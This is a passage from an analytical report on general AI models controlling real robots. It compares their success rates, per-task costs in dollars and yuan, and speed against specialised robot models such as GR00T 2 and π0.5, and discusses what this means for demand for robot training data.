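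Results on real robots are weaker. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and uses 115 dollars (771 yuan) of model tokens, roughly what an hour of teleoperation data costs. Playground, which ranks robot models, projects that if the pace since September continues, the best model could finish nine in ten within a year, each in about three minutes and for 12 dollars (80 yuan). At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is based on only three months of progress, and most of the recent jump came from two models released within days of each other.

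With GR00T 2, a company pays perhaps 25 to 50 yuan once, for five demonstrations, and can then repeat the task as often as it likes, while a general model that controls the robot directly costs money every time. At 80 yuan a task, the general model would still cost about three times an AgiBot operator's hourly pay, so it suits odd jobs better than factory work. A company can avoid the repeated cost by having the model write a program that then runs without it. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test in which programs developed with Claude controlled a real two-armed robot through eight tasks, with no model running during the trials. If this works for many more tasks, some of them will need no demonstrations.

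Specialised models keep their advantage in speed and touch. In one test by the robotics company Galbot, a 30-second run of a walking robot took 250 calls to Astra at nearly 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to pause for almost three hours in total. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), which reports Galbot's tests, also found that Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. On the RoboDojo tasks Galbot chose, Astra and π0.5 together reached 48% success, with Astra correcting the target and preparing the contact before π0.5 took over. *VICTR* (2026), a study of learning from examples at run time, likewise found in a pilot on a real robot that Astra planned well but had physical weaknesses, and that demonstrations helped it less than they helped π0.5.

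General models may be using robot data too. Playground compared their robot ratings with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding ability predicted, giving it about nine times the predicted odds of beating a rival. Playground suspects that the laboratories now fine-tune their models for robot use, though its public results can't confirm this. If so, the laboratories are new customers for robot data, with far more money than most robotics companies. General models would still change the forecast, because a model that can already interpret the scene and the instruction needs data mainly for movement and contact. The 100 million hours of ordinary household video might then be mostly unnecessary, while a small stock of recordings with force and touch would become more valuable.
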